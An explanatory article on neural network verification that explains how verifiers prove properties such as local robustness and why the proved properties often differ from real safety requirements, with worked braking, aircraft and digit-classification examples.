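# Simplified properties in neural network verification: what the proofs show about safety

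## What a verifier proves about a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the network has a stated property for every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this, because each test covers one input and the set usually contains infinitely many. Similar proofs for ordinary programs date back to at least 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials was correct, as Albarghouthi recounts in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Engineers now want such proofs for neural networks in cars, aircraft and medical diagnosis, where a rare error can kill someone.

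People who ask for such a proof usually have a safety requirement in mind. This is a statement about what must be true of the world or the whole system for the application to be safe, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians". A verifier, the program that constructs the proof, proves or refutes a narrower mathematical statement about the network's numerical inputs and outputs, called the checked property. Verification results are hard to interpret mainly because the checked property differs from the safety requirement.

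### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of constants b (the biases) and applies a simple function f, the activation function, to each result:

x ↦ f(Ax + b)

The output of one layer is the input of the next. Much of the theory of verification concerns networks whose activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

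ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It is "active" in the first case and "inactive" in the second. Exact verifiers depend on ReLU networks being piecewise linear, which means that the network reduces to a linear formula once the state of every ReLU is known.

The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compare two networks of the same shape, each with two inputs, three ReLUs and one output. One has simple weights and computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and it is much less clear what it computes. For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so it seems to compute the maximum with a small error.

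A specification turns that impression into a claim that a machine can check. It is a pair: a condition on the inputs (the precondition) and a condition on the outputs (the postcondition). If X is the set of inputs that meet the precondition, f is the network and ψ is the postcondition, the claim is

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

One possible property for Bollig's untidy network is that the output is within 1 of the larger input whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 100. This property is false, although it holds at all three test points. At (100, 0), one of the ReLUs becomes inactive and the output is 107.9. A concrete input that violates the checked property, like this one, is a counterexample. The counterexamples form a thin wedge where the second input is tiny compared with the first, and they fill about 3 per cent of the square. Three random tests would miss the wedge roughly nine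 times in ten.

Verifiers usually check a property by looking for a counterexample. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes this as a search for some x in X for which ψ(f(x)) fails. Finding one refutes the property, and showing that none exists proves it. VNN-LIB, the common file format for these queries, expresses the conditions on x and f(x) as linear constraints on input and output variables. A requirement must be written in this limited language before a standard tool can accept it.

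A sound verifier reports a property as proved only if the property holds. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves every property that holds and refutes every one that does not. Soundness makes the result a proof, but it is easy to achieve on its own, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. They quickly prove what they can and answer "unknown" for the rest.

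### Bounds and branching

The fast incomplete methods work by bound propagation: they push a range of inputs through the network and compute a range that is certain to contain every possible output. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how this goes and where it fails. Let

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1,

and let the property be that y is at least 0.5. On this range both terms rise together, so y is always exactly 1 and the property holds comfortably.

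Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, bounds each quantity separately. Since x lies between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) does too, and both x + 1 and ReLU(x + 1) lie between 1 and 2. To get a lower bound in any layer, the method combines each positive weight with the lower end of its input's range and each negative weight with the upper end. The lower bound on y is therefore the smallest first term minus the largest second term, 1 − 1 = 0, and the upper bound is 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct, but they don't establish that y is at least 0.5, so the answer is "unknown".

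This calculation ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x. The lower bound of 0 requires x = 0 in the first term and x = 1 in the second, which is impossible for a single input. In deep networks, this looseness in the bounds accumulates from layer to layer. In one experiment, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with interval bounds inside parts of a six-layer network, and the final bounds moved by as much as 792 units but remained sound.

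Branch-and-bound recovers the lost precision by splitting the problem and bounding each part. Here it can split the input range at x = 0.5. On the lower half, ReLU(x + 1) lies between 1 and 1.5 and ReLU(x) between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0.5 and 1.5. On the upper half, ReLU(x + 1) lies between 1.5 and 2 and ReLU(x) between 0.5 and 1, so y again lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The property holds on both halves, which together cover every input, so the proof is complete.

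In this example, proving a tighter bound takes more pieces. A piece of width w gives bounds of 1 − w and 1 + w, so proving that y is at least 0.99 takes 100 pieces. Proving that y is at least 1, which is also true, would take infinitely many. If a network had d inputs and each had to be divided into 100 parts, the number of pieces would be 100 to the power d.

Better bounds help. The CROWN family of methods carries linear expressions in the original input through the network instead of bare intervals. On the range from 0 to 1 both ReLUs are active, so the method computes (x + 1) − x = 1 and has the exact answer without splitting. When the input z of a ReLU could have either sign, lying between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, the method encloses the bent function between two straight lines:

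λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with λ anywhere from 0 to 1.

Suppose x may now range from −1 to 1. Intervals put y between −1 and 2. The straight lines (taking λ = 1) put y between (x + 1)/2 and 1, hence between 0 and 1, which is the exact range of y. The property is false on this wider input range, since y = 0 at x = −1. Only the input range has changed, so the statement "the network satisfies the property" means nothing unless the range is given.

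Complete verifiers for ReLU networks can also branch on the state of a ReLU, with one case for active and one for inactive. Once every state is fixed, the remaining problem is linear, and standard methods solve it exactly. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of states, so the search must end. A search that cuts the input range under interval bounds is not guaranteed to end, as the case of "y is at least 1" shows. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, from 2021 to 2024, combines optimised linear bounds with this kind of branching and evaluates thousands of cases in parallel on graphics processors.

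### The cost of an exact answer

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) began the modern approach by introducing the verifier of the same name. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, the classic procedure for solving systems of linear constraints. While searching for a solution, it lets the ReLU equations be violated temporarily. It then repairs them one by one, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repeated repairs have failed. The test networks came from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and had 300 ReLUs each. Trying every combination of states would mean solving 2³⁰⁰ linear problems, but splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the states of all the others.

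Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour time limit. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds. The linear-programming solver Gurobi solved three, and none of the others solved more than two.

The same paper contains the theoretical reason why no tool can be fast on everything. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete: it belongs to a large class of search problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is efficient in every case, and an efficient algorithm for one would give an efficient algorithm for all. The argument encodes logic puzzles as networks. Take a clause "a or b or c", where each variable is 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

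1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Add up one such expression for each of n clauses, and the total can reach n only if some assignment satisfies all the clauses at once. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would thus solve every puzzle of this type, known as 3-SAT. The question a safety engineer asks, whether the property holds for every input, is the complement of this search. A corollary in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) gives its class as coNP-complete, which is no easier.

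The original proof that the problem is in NP had gaps. It relied on guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but did not show that the guessed numbers could be written in a reasonable number of digits. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired this by guessing the state of every ReLU instead, then using linear programming to check whether a counterexample exists for that guess. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output, but becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs is bounded.

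Verification is somewhat easier when a network has few inputs. The number of linear pieces in a ReLU network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each grows at most on the order of n^(dL). With 5 inputs and 50 neurons per layer, that is about 300 million for one hidden layer and about 10¹⁷ for two. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that essentially no method beats enumerating the pieces in the worst case, provided that 3-SAT requires exponential time, as most theorists believe.

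These results concern worst-case networks, and trained networks may be easier to verify. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, the hardness does not depend on delicate numerical coincidences in the weights. Even with random noise added to every weight, no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Because the problem is NP-complete, verification may take impractically long, and only experiments show whether it does for a particular network and property.

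In the Reluplex experiments, Katz and colleagues picked an arbitrary input and checked whether the network's decision stayed the same when every input coordinate could change by up to a given radius. For this input, the decision stayed the same at every radius they tried.

| Radius | Time to prove (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 14,560 |

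Verifying a radius ten times larger took about 2,400 times as long on the same network and around the same input. Most ReLUs can have only one state in a small region, but more of them can be either active or inactive in a larger one, so the verifier has more cases to split. Anyone with a fixed computing budget therefore has a reason to verify small regions, whatever the application needs.

### Requirements without a formula

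Properties are also simplified because nobody can write down the full specification, and more computing power would not change that. A pedestrian detector should report a pedestrian exactly when the image shows one, but verifying this would require writing "this image shows a pedestrian" as a formula over pixel values, which nobody can do. Bollig uses cats and dogs to make the same point, and adds that if we could write the condition down, we would probably not need a neural network. Albarghouthi likewise calls full functional correctness an unrealistic goal in deep learning, because people turn to learning for tasks they cannot define.

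Specifications are easier to write when the network's inputs have a physical meaning. Albarghouthi gives the example of a robot controller that must never choose "right" when there is an obstacle to the right. This is an ordinary specification if the obstacle's position is one of the inputs. If the input is a camera image, "there is an obstacle to the right" is as hard to express as "there is a pedestrian". Even with meaningful inputs, somebody must think of the properties worth checking, and Albarghouthi expects that a domain expert might still miss corner cases in aircraft collision avoidance. He and others argue that specification is harder than verification.

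### Local robustness

Researchers needed a property that they could state for an image classifier without defining its task. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explained that obtaining a specification is a key challenge. One can write properties for each system separately or look for properties that are desirable in every network, such as robustness to small changes to the input. Robustness was also a practical concern, because attackers had shown that alterations invisible to a human could change a classifier's answer.

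The definition starts from a reference input x₀, say one photograph. Around it lies a perturbation set, which contains the altered versions that the proof is to cover. The usual choice is a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed mathematical distance ε of x₀. Writing N(x) for the label that the network assigns to x, the network is locally robust at x₀ if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, N(x) = N(x₀).

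The distance is often the maximum norm, which is the largest change in any single coordinate. For a greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, every pixel may become lighter or darker by up to 0.1, independently of the others. With this norm, the precondition is just a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, and the negated postcondition is that some other label scores at least as high as the original one. Both are linear, so a verifier like Reluplex can use them directly.

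The formula has no term for pedestrians. The person in the photograph enters it only through the choice of x₀, an image whose content a human can identify. The formula is based on the idea that a change too small to matter to a person should not significantly affect the network's output. The same formula can therefore be used for road scenes, handwritten digits and recorded speech, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin still describe local robustness as the most widely studied property in the field.

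Katz and colleagues named two drawbacks at the outset. A proof at one reference input may not apply to inputs outside its ball. Somebody also has to choose ε separately for each reference input, because a tiny alteration may rightly change the label of a photograph near the boundary between two labels. They also considered global robustness, which limits how much the output may change between nearby inputs anywhere in the input domain, and found it much harder to check.

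Another weakness is that the formula compares the network only with itself, so a network that labels every image "no pedestrian" is locally robust everywhere, for every ε. If the network misreads the reference photograph, a successful proof shows that it misreads every image in the ball. Some definitions, including that of Vorobyov and Ilyushin, therefore require the correct label throughout the ball instead of the network's own. A person must judge the correct label for each reference input, and that label is the only information about the task that the property contains.

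Suppose a verifier proves that a car's pedestrian detector is locally robust, with the correct label, at a thousand test photographs. Four simplifications separate this result from the requirement that the car brakes for pedestrians. First, the proof covers only images close to those photographs, and the car will meet scenes that resemble none of them. Second, it covers only small, independent changes to pixels, and rain, glare or a different camera angle changes an image in other ways. Third, it concerns a single run of the network from image to label, but braking also depends on the rest of the software, the brakes and what happens over the following seconds. Fourth, it usually describes an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the network in the car computes with rounded numbers on particular hardware.

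## When a proof of a simpler property supports the requirement

A thousand proofs of local robustness for a pedestrian detector may be good evidence that the car brakes for pedestrians, or almost no evidence, depending on how the two statements are logically related. A result about the checked property P is evidence about the requirement R only if one follows from the other or some further fact connects them.

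### Stronger, weaker and unrelated properties

The relations are easiest to see when the requirement is simple to state. Suppose a sensor measures the distance d to the nearest obstacle, and a network takes only d as input and returns "brake" or "don't brake". The requirement R is that the network returns "brake" for every d below 10 m.

An engineer who wants a safety margin might check a stronger property P, that the network returns "brake" for every d below 12 m. P implies the requirement R, so a proof of P also proves R. A counterexample to P may be a false alarm, because a network that fails only at 11 m violates P but meets R.

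With fewer computing resources, the engineer might check only that the network returns "brake" below 5 m. This property P is weaker than the requirement R, since R implies P. A counterexample at 4 m also refutes R. A proof of P shows only that the network meets a necessary condition for R, and leaves its behavior between 5 and 10 m unverified. Ordinary testing is an extreme case, because each passed test establishes the requirement at a single input.

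Often neither statement implies the other, so a result about P alone doesn't show whether R holds. This can happen even when P looks closely tied to its purpose. Albarghouthi describes a check on an aircraft collision-avoidance network that scores each steering action, and the aircraft takes the action with the lowest score. The check requires the score for doing nothing to be below 1,500 when the intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, because an aircraft should not swerve to avoid something so distant. If doing nothing scores 1,400 and a hard left turn scores 1,300, the property holds but the aircraft swerves. If doing nothing scores 1,600 and every other action scores 1,700, the property fails but the aircraft flies straight.

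P can establish the requirement when combined with a further claim Q, called a linking assumption. If Q is that every other action scores at least 1,500 in the same situations, then P and Q together imply that the aircraft does nothing. A verifier could check this Q too, or compare the scores directly, because both are linear conditions on the network's outputs. Most linking assumptions, however, are claims about the world, which a verifier for neural networks cannot check.

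### What a linking assumption has to do

Requirements engineers worked out this structure for conventional software. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) places requirements in the environment, the part of the world where people observe and judge the software's effects. A specification may mention only the events and states that the software shares with that environment, such as a motor switch or a sensor reading. Jackson therefore also asks for a description of the environment, and the requirement must follow from the specification and this description together. The specification corresponds to P and the description to Q.

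One of his examples is a lift that has to stop at a floor. The software cannot read the car's position directly. It receives only a sensor signal, which is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. A rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor switches off, so software that cuts the motor as soon as the signal comes on will stop the car 0.25 inches below the floor. If worn brakes let the car travel 12 inches instead, the same software will stop it 3.75 inches above the floor. The software still meets its specification, and any proof of that remains valid.

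It is always possible to write down a linking assumption Q, because "if P then R" qualifies, but that only restates the gap. A useful Q is one that people can investigate separately, as a lift engineer can measure stopping distances. Jackson adds that the description must fit the environment as it will be once the system is running, which is hard to predict where human habits are involved. For instance, drivers who come to rely on automatic braking might follow other cars more closely.

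Sometimes no true assumption is strong enough. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment does not identify passengers, so no software can meet this requirement until somebody changes the equipment. Similarly, if a braking network's sensor does not detect some kind of obstacle, no proof about the network can show that the system meets a requirement to brake for it.

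### Local robustness in the braking example

Neither local robustness nor correctness implies the other. To see this, suppose we extend the braking requirement so that every distance has one right answer: "brake" below 10 m and "don't brake" from 10 m upwards. Suppose also that a trained network has a slightly wrong threshold and returns "brake" only below 9.2 m, so it is wrong from 9.2 m up to 10 m. The table gives the local robustness result for this network at three reference inputs, and for a perfect network at one of them.

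| Network's threshold | Reference input | Radius | Distances covered | Robustness check | Network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 m | 15 m | 2 m | 13 to 17 m | Proved | All right |
| 9.2 m | 10.5 m | 0.8 m | 9.7 to 11.3 m | Proved | Wrong from 9.7 m up to 10 m |
| 9.2 m | 9.5 m | 0.2 m | 9.3 to 9.7 m | Proved | All wrong |
| 10 m | 10.5 m | 0.8 m | 9.7 to 11.3 m | Refuted | All right |

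The faulty network passes every time, even where all its answers are wrong. The perfect network fails at 10.5 m because it correctly changes its answer at 10 m. Retraining it to pass that check would make it worse, because the threshold would have to move down to 9.7 m or lower, or above 11.3 m.

What would turn the proof into evidence of correctness? Write N(x) for the network's label, T(x) for the true label and x₀ for the reference input. For every x in the ball, we need

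N(x) = N(x₀) = T(x₀) = T(x).

The verifier proves the equality on the left. The middle equality requires the network to classify the reference input correctly, which a person can check by labelling that input. The equality on the right requires the true label to be constant throughout the ball. This is a claim about the world that covers infinitely many inputs, and the network's outputs are not evidence for it.

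At 9.5 m the middle equality fails. A definition of robustness that requires the reference input's correct label throughout the ball rules out this error, since the network would have to return "brake" there. The definition does not rule out the error at 10.5 m, where the network returns "don't brake" throughout the ball. That label is correct for the reference input but wrong in part of the ball, because the radius exceeds 0.5 m, the most that this reference input allows. An engineer can calculate this limit because the true boundary is known to be at 10 m. Photographs have no such formula, so the claim that the true label is constant rests on human judgement of whether an altered image still shows the same thing.

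If both parts of the linking assumption hold, a counterexample to the simpler property also violates the requirement. With a reference input of 9 m and a radius of 0.9 m, the right answer is "brake" throughout, and the faulty network gives that answer at 9 m. The check now fails, for example at 9.5 m, where the network makes a real error. Even without a label for the reference input, a counterexample would show that the network misclassifies at least one of the two inputs, because they have the same true label but different outputs.

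Katz and colleagues proposed a softer definition for inputs near a boundary. It requires each label's score to stay within a tolerance of its value at the reference input throughout the ball, rather than requiring the label to stay the same. They tried it at five arbitrary inputs to a collision-avoidance network, with a fixed radius. Three passed with a tolerance of 0.01, four with 0.02 and all five with 0.03. How to choose the tolerance remained an open problem. A braking network whose scores change gradually enough can pass this check at 10.5 m whether it is perfect or has its threshold at 9.2 m, because the check still compares the network's scores only with its own scores at the reference input.

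Networks that are robust and wrong also occur in practice. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) computed the largest radius at which a verifier could prove local robustness around each image in a set. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the average radius was 0.0227 for ten correctly classified images and 0.0056 for ten misclassified ones. Misclassified images thus have robust regions around them too, though these tend to be smaller.

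Liu and colleagues used this difference to reject doubtful inputs while a network is running. On a larger digit network with 98.6 per cent accuracy, they rejected every image with a proved radius below 0.01. This removed 75 per cent of the misclassified images and 3 per cent of the correctly classified ones. If those rates held generally, the share of errors among the accepted images would fall from about 1.4 to 0.4 per cent. Robustness is useful here as a statistical signal of correctness, but a quarter of the misclassified images still passed. The signal was less reliable on a network that classified small colour photographs with 74 per cent accuracy, where correctly classified images and the adversarial images from one common attack had almost the same radii.

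### Vacuous proofs

A proof of a property may also be vacuous. If no input meets the precondition, the statement "for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds" is true of every network, because no input can violate it.

A mistake about units can cause this. Suppose the braking network expects distances divided by 100, so that its inputs lie between 0 and 1. An engineer keeps this limit in the precondition but, thinking in metres, adds that the distance is between 5 and 10. No number satisfies both conditions, so a sound verifier can prove any postcondition. The postcondition can also be trivial. If a network ends in a ReLU, "the output is at least 0" holds for all weights.

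The problem is familiar from model checking, a family of methods for proving properties of hardware and software designs by exploring their possible states. The standard example is the property "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in a design that answers all requests but also in one where a fault prevents any request from being sent. Practitioners therefore began to look for mistakes behind successful proofs as well as failed ones.

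*Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, points out that some definitions of vacuity need computationally intensive algorithms to detect it, while studies report that engineers regard some of the detected cases as harmless. A user may therefore wait a long time for a warning of no interest. For example, engineers have no reason to worry when a chip sold without some optional feature vacuously satisfies every property about that feature.

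For a neural network with a linear precondition, the most basic test is easy to run. The engineer keeps the precondition and uses the verifier to try to prove something impossible, such as 1 < 0. If the proof succeeds, no input meets the precondition. This test cannot detect a property that is too weak. For example, even a network that always returns "don't brake" satisfies local robustness.

### Proofs about a model of the world

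On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Officials doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argues that a proof that the system's program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

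Smith argues that people design programs using a model of the world that includes some things and leaves out others, as any usable model must. The designers at Thule left the moon out of their model, so a formal specification based on that model would have left it out too. A proof compares the program with the specification and does not check how well the model fits the world. A simulation has the same limit if its builders use the same model. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to say that such proofs show "relative consistency" rather than "correctness".

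He separates this from the more ordinary difficulty of writing down what one wants. Suppose a program must split a number C into factors, and the specification requires two numbers A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, a program can meet it by answering 1 and 14. The programmer rules out 1 as a factor, and the next version answers −1 and −14. The specification is weaker than the requirement, and somebody who notices can strengthen it. The false alarm at Thule instead came from a wrong linking assumption, roughly that only missiles would return such a signal. Strengthening the specification would have helped only after someone realized that the moon could return one too.

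In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, Nancy Leveson, an engineer known for her work on software accidents, similarly blames unsafe requirements for "virtually all accidents involving software".

Smith shows that a proof about a program cannot establish the linking assumption. Engineers can still support that assumption by measuring, testing and observing the system in use. Smith valued proving because it forces people to make their model explicit and often exposes simple mistakes. He regarded the proof as insurance on top of experience in real conditions.

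In *Program and Code*, Hähnle calls the mathematical object the "program" and what runs on a device the "code", and he uses this distinction to reject a well-known claim that verification is impossible. There is a risk of drawing too much from this argument, because a proof about the program can be sound, but separate evidence is needed to show that the running code and its surroundings match the program.

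### Where errors remained in verified software

If Smith is right, the remaining errors in verified software should lie mostly outside what the proof covers. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such errors in three research prototypes. Each prototype keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and its developers had proved that their code follows a protocol for keeping the copies consistent. Over more than eight months of code review and testing, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs.

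| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface between the verified code and the network, disk or operating system | 11 | A server crashed when a client's request arrived in two parts |
| Specification | 2 | An assertion repeated a condition that was already true at that point, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool overlooked crashes of the prover and then accepted any program, including one that asserted "false" |
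| Protocols | 0 | |

The proofs were effective for the part they covered. Protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to implement, and all four unverified systems Fonseca and colleagues examined had protocol bugs reported within one year, 12 in total. They warn against comparing the overall numbers, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Three prototypes and 16 bugs are also a small sample. The only earlier study of this type that the researchers knew of had a similar result. Of more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, 11 were in a compiler with a formal proof.

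Most of the bugs came from false linking assumptions. Developers had assumed that a network never duplicates a message, or that a disk write either finishes or does not happen. Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang. In one case, the crash occurred inside a function generated from verified code, which ran out of stack memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover stack memory.

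One of the specification bugs shows how a proof can succeed for a weaker property than users expect. Clients of such a system often resend a request when a reply is late, and the server should carry it out only once. The code did this correctly, but the specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers agreed that the specification lacked this guarantee but did not consider the omission a bug, because they had a different understanding of the consistency property they had set out to prove.

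Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component can violate its proved property only if people make two matching mistakes, one in the code and one in the specification or verifier. Basic local robustness lacks this redundancy. The network supplies both the output and the reference label, so a single mistake can make both wrong, as with the braking network at 9.5 m.

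The researchers also turned their seven-line experiment into a general test. Their tool disables parts of the code at random and checks whether verification still succeeds. Success would suggest that the specification is incomplete. Depending on the function, the tool needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average to find a change that removed the protection against repeated requests and still passed verification. An engineer can do the same with a neural network by running the planned checks on a version with a known fault. If a set of robustness checks passes with the braking threshold at 9.2 m, the checks do not detect the fault between 9.2 and 10 m. The engineer then needs correctly labelled reference inputs in that range, or a different property.

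## From selected inputs to every input in use

Once in use, a network receives inputs that nobody selected for verification. A system's operational domain is the set of conditions in which it should work. For a pedestrian detector, these include streets, weather and people that appear in no test set. Local robustness proofs cover only the balls around chosen photographs, so any conclusion about the rest of the domain needs a further argument.

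### How little the balls cover

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 3,072 numbers. If each number lies between 0 and 1, the possible images form a cube with 3,072 dimensions. A ball of radius 8/255 in the maximum norm is a smaller cube with sides of 16/255, so it fills at most this share of the whole:

(16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴

A trillion balls that did not overlap would fill about 10⁻³⁶⁸² of the cube. No verification effort can cover the input space this way.

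Volume is a strict measure, though, because almost every point in the cube looks like random noise, which a pedestrian detector does not have to handle. It matters more whether the balls around known images contain new real images.

In MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, a verified ball of the usual radius around one test image contains no other test image. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the distance from each test image to its nearest neighbour in the test set. Even the closest pair was 0.33 apart, far more than the usual radius. The maximum norm depends only on the pixel that changes most, so moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white and put the new image at a distance close to 1.

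Faster verifiers would not solve this problem. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) shows a test image of a 1 and the training image closest to it. An adversarial example, a slightly altered image that the network misclassifies, lies at a distance of 0.2 from that training image, and the test image is further away. A ball large enough to reach the test image would therefore contain the adversarial example, and the network would not be robust in it. Geng and colleagues report that balls around the training images cover none of the test images, and they compare such specifications to an overfitted model, which fits the data it was built from and little else.

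### Patterns of active neurons

Two images of the same digit can differ greatly in their pixels and still activate mostly the same neurons. Geng and colleagues use this to define larger regions. A neural activation pattern requires some neurons to be active and others to be inactive, and leaves the rest free. An input follows the pattern if it meets these requirements.

The researchers extract one pattern per label from the training images. For each neuron, their algorithm calculates the share of the label's images that activate it. The pattern requires the neuron to be active if this share is at least δ and inactive if it is at most 1 − δ, so lowering δ makes the pattern stricter. In one example, a six-neuron network classifies points on a plane. Eight of the ten points with a certain label produce the states (+, −, −, +, −, +), where + means active, and the other two differ only in the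 second neuron. With δ = 1, the pattern leaves the second neuron free and all ten points follow it. With δ = 0.8, the pattern would also require the second neuron to be inactive, so two points would no longer follow it.

Writing P for the pattern of label ℓ, the checked property is

for every input x that follows P, N(x) = ℓ.

This formula has no reference input or radius. A standard verifier can handle it because requiring a ReLU to be active or inactive is a linear condition on the ReLU's input. Each such condition also removes a case split, which often makes the proof easier.

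For digit 1 and δ = 0.99, Geng and colleagues proved the property over the entire input space of an MNIST network. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84 per cent) follow the pattern. The paper's abstract gives the 84 per cent figure for "the data on MNIST", but it applies only to digit 1. The paper also gives counts for the other digits.

| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern for 1 | Test images of any digit that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
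|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 99% | 97% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 84% | 78% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 29% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 11% | 8% | 0 |

The 84 per cent is the share of the test set's 1s that fall inside the verified region (recall), not the network's accuracy. The network may well classify the other 176 images correctly, but the proof does not cover them.

The loosest patterns, at δ = 1, cover nearly every input but don't work as specifications. For any two of these patterns, the researchers could construct an input that follows both. The network gives that input only one label, so at most one of the ten patterns can guarantee its label for every input that follows it. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no input follows two patterns.

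Results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, were weaker. There the researchers checked only those inputs in a ball that also follow a pattern. They took seven photographs around which the network was known not to be robust. With a radius of 0.12, ten times the original, and δ = 0.9, the verifier succeeded for three of the seven, and in each case it ruled out only one wrong label. The misclassified images near these photographs still exist, but they either fall outside the pattern or are given a wrong label that the check did not consider.

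A more basic objection to patterns is that a specification taken from the network may repeat the network's mistakes. Suppose a network has learned to treat a 7 with a faint top bar as a 1. These 7s may activate the same neurons as real 1s and so follow the same pattern. If they do, the verifier proves that the network labels both the 7s and the 1s as 1. The linking assumption here is that every input that follows the pattern for 1 shows a 1. As with local robustness, the proof cannot establish this.

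The right-hand column of the table contains possible cases of this. At δ = 0.99, 24 test images follow the pattern of a digit other than the one on their label. Geng and colleagues print several conflicting images and argue that a human would often agree with the network rather than the label. They may be right about those images, but a person had to look at them to decide.

In the follow-up paper, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) loosen the patterns as far as the proof allows. They start from a strict pattern, remove one neuron at a time and rerun the verifier, leaving the neuron out if the proof still succeeds. For three MNIST digits, this reduced the patterns from 712–751 neurons to 480–506.

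| Digit | Test images covered before | Test images covered after | Calls to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 99% | 751 |
| 1 | 70% | 99% | 745 |
| 4 | 75% | 97% | 712 |

The starting figure for digit 1 is well below the 84 per cent in the first paper, and the second paper does not explain the difference. A faster version, which removes random groups of neurons, needed only 25 to 33 calls and covered 93 or 94 per cent of the test images.

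These are large gains in coverage, but the objection still applies. The largest region in which every input gets the label 1 is the set of all inputs that the network labels 1, so the property is true there by definition, however many mistakes the network makes. As a pattern loosens toward this set, its coverage approaches the network's test accuracy on the digit, and the proof adds less to what testing has already shown.

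Coverage results are less encouraging in collision avoidance, where researchers can plot the whole region in which a network for unmanned aircraft should advise a weak left turn. For one head-on encounter, Geng and colleagues found that verified balls around three reference points covered 4 per cent of that region. A pattern learned from the same three points covered 11 per cent, and even a loosened pattern learned from the entire region covered only 32 per cent.

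A pattern may be more useful as a filter while the network is running. Running the network reveals the state of every neuron, so the system can easily check whether a new input follows the pattern and treat inputs that don't with caution. Geng and colleagues tried this on VGG-19, an image classifier whose final layers alone have 8,192 neurons in their analysis, too many to verify. The patterns covered about 40 per cent of each class's training images on average and rejected every adversarial example from two standard attacks. This is experimental evidence rather than proof, and an attacker who knew the pattern could try to find misclassified images that follow it.

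### What a random sample supports

Proofs around test inputs can also support a statistical conclusion about future inputs. Suppose an engineer draws 100 inputs at random, and the verifier proves local robustness with the correct label around each of them. Let p be the share of all such inputs for which this would succeed. The probability of 100 successes in a row is p¹⁰⁰. If p were 0.97, it would be

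0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048,

and for any smaller p it would be lower still. A result this good would therefore occur less than 5 per cent of the time if the share were below 97 per cent. In the usual statistical language, at least 97 per cent of such inputs are verifiable, with 95 per cent confidence.

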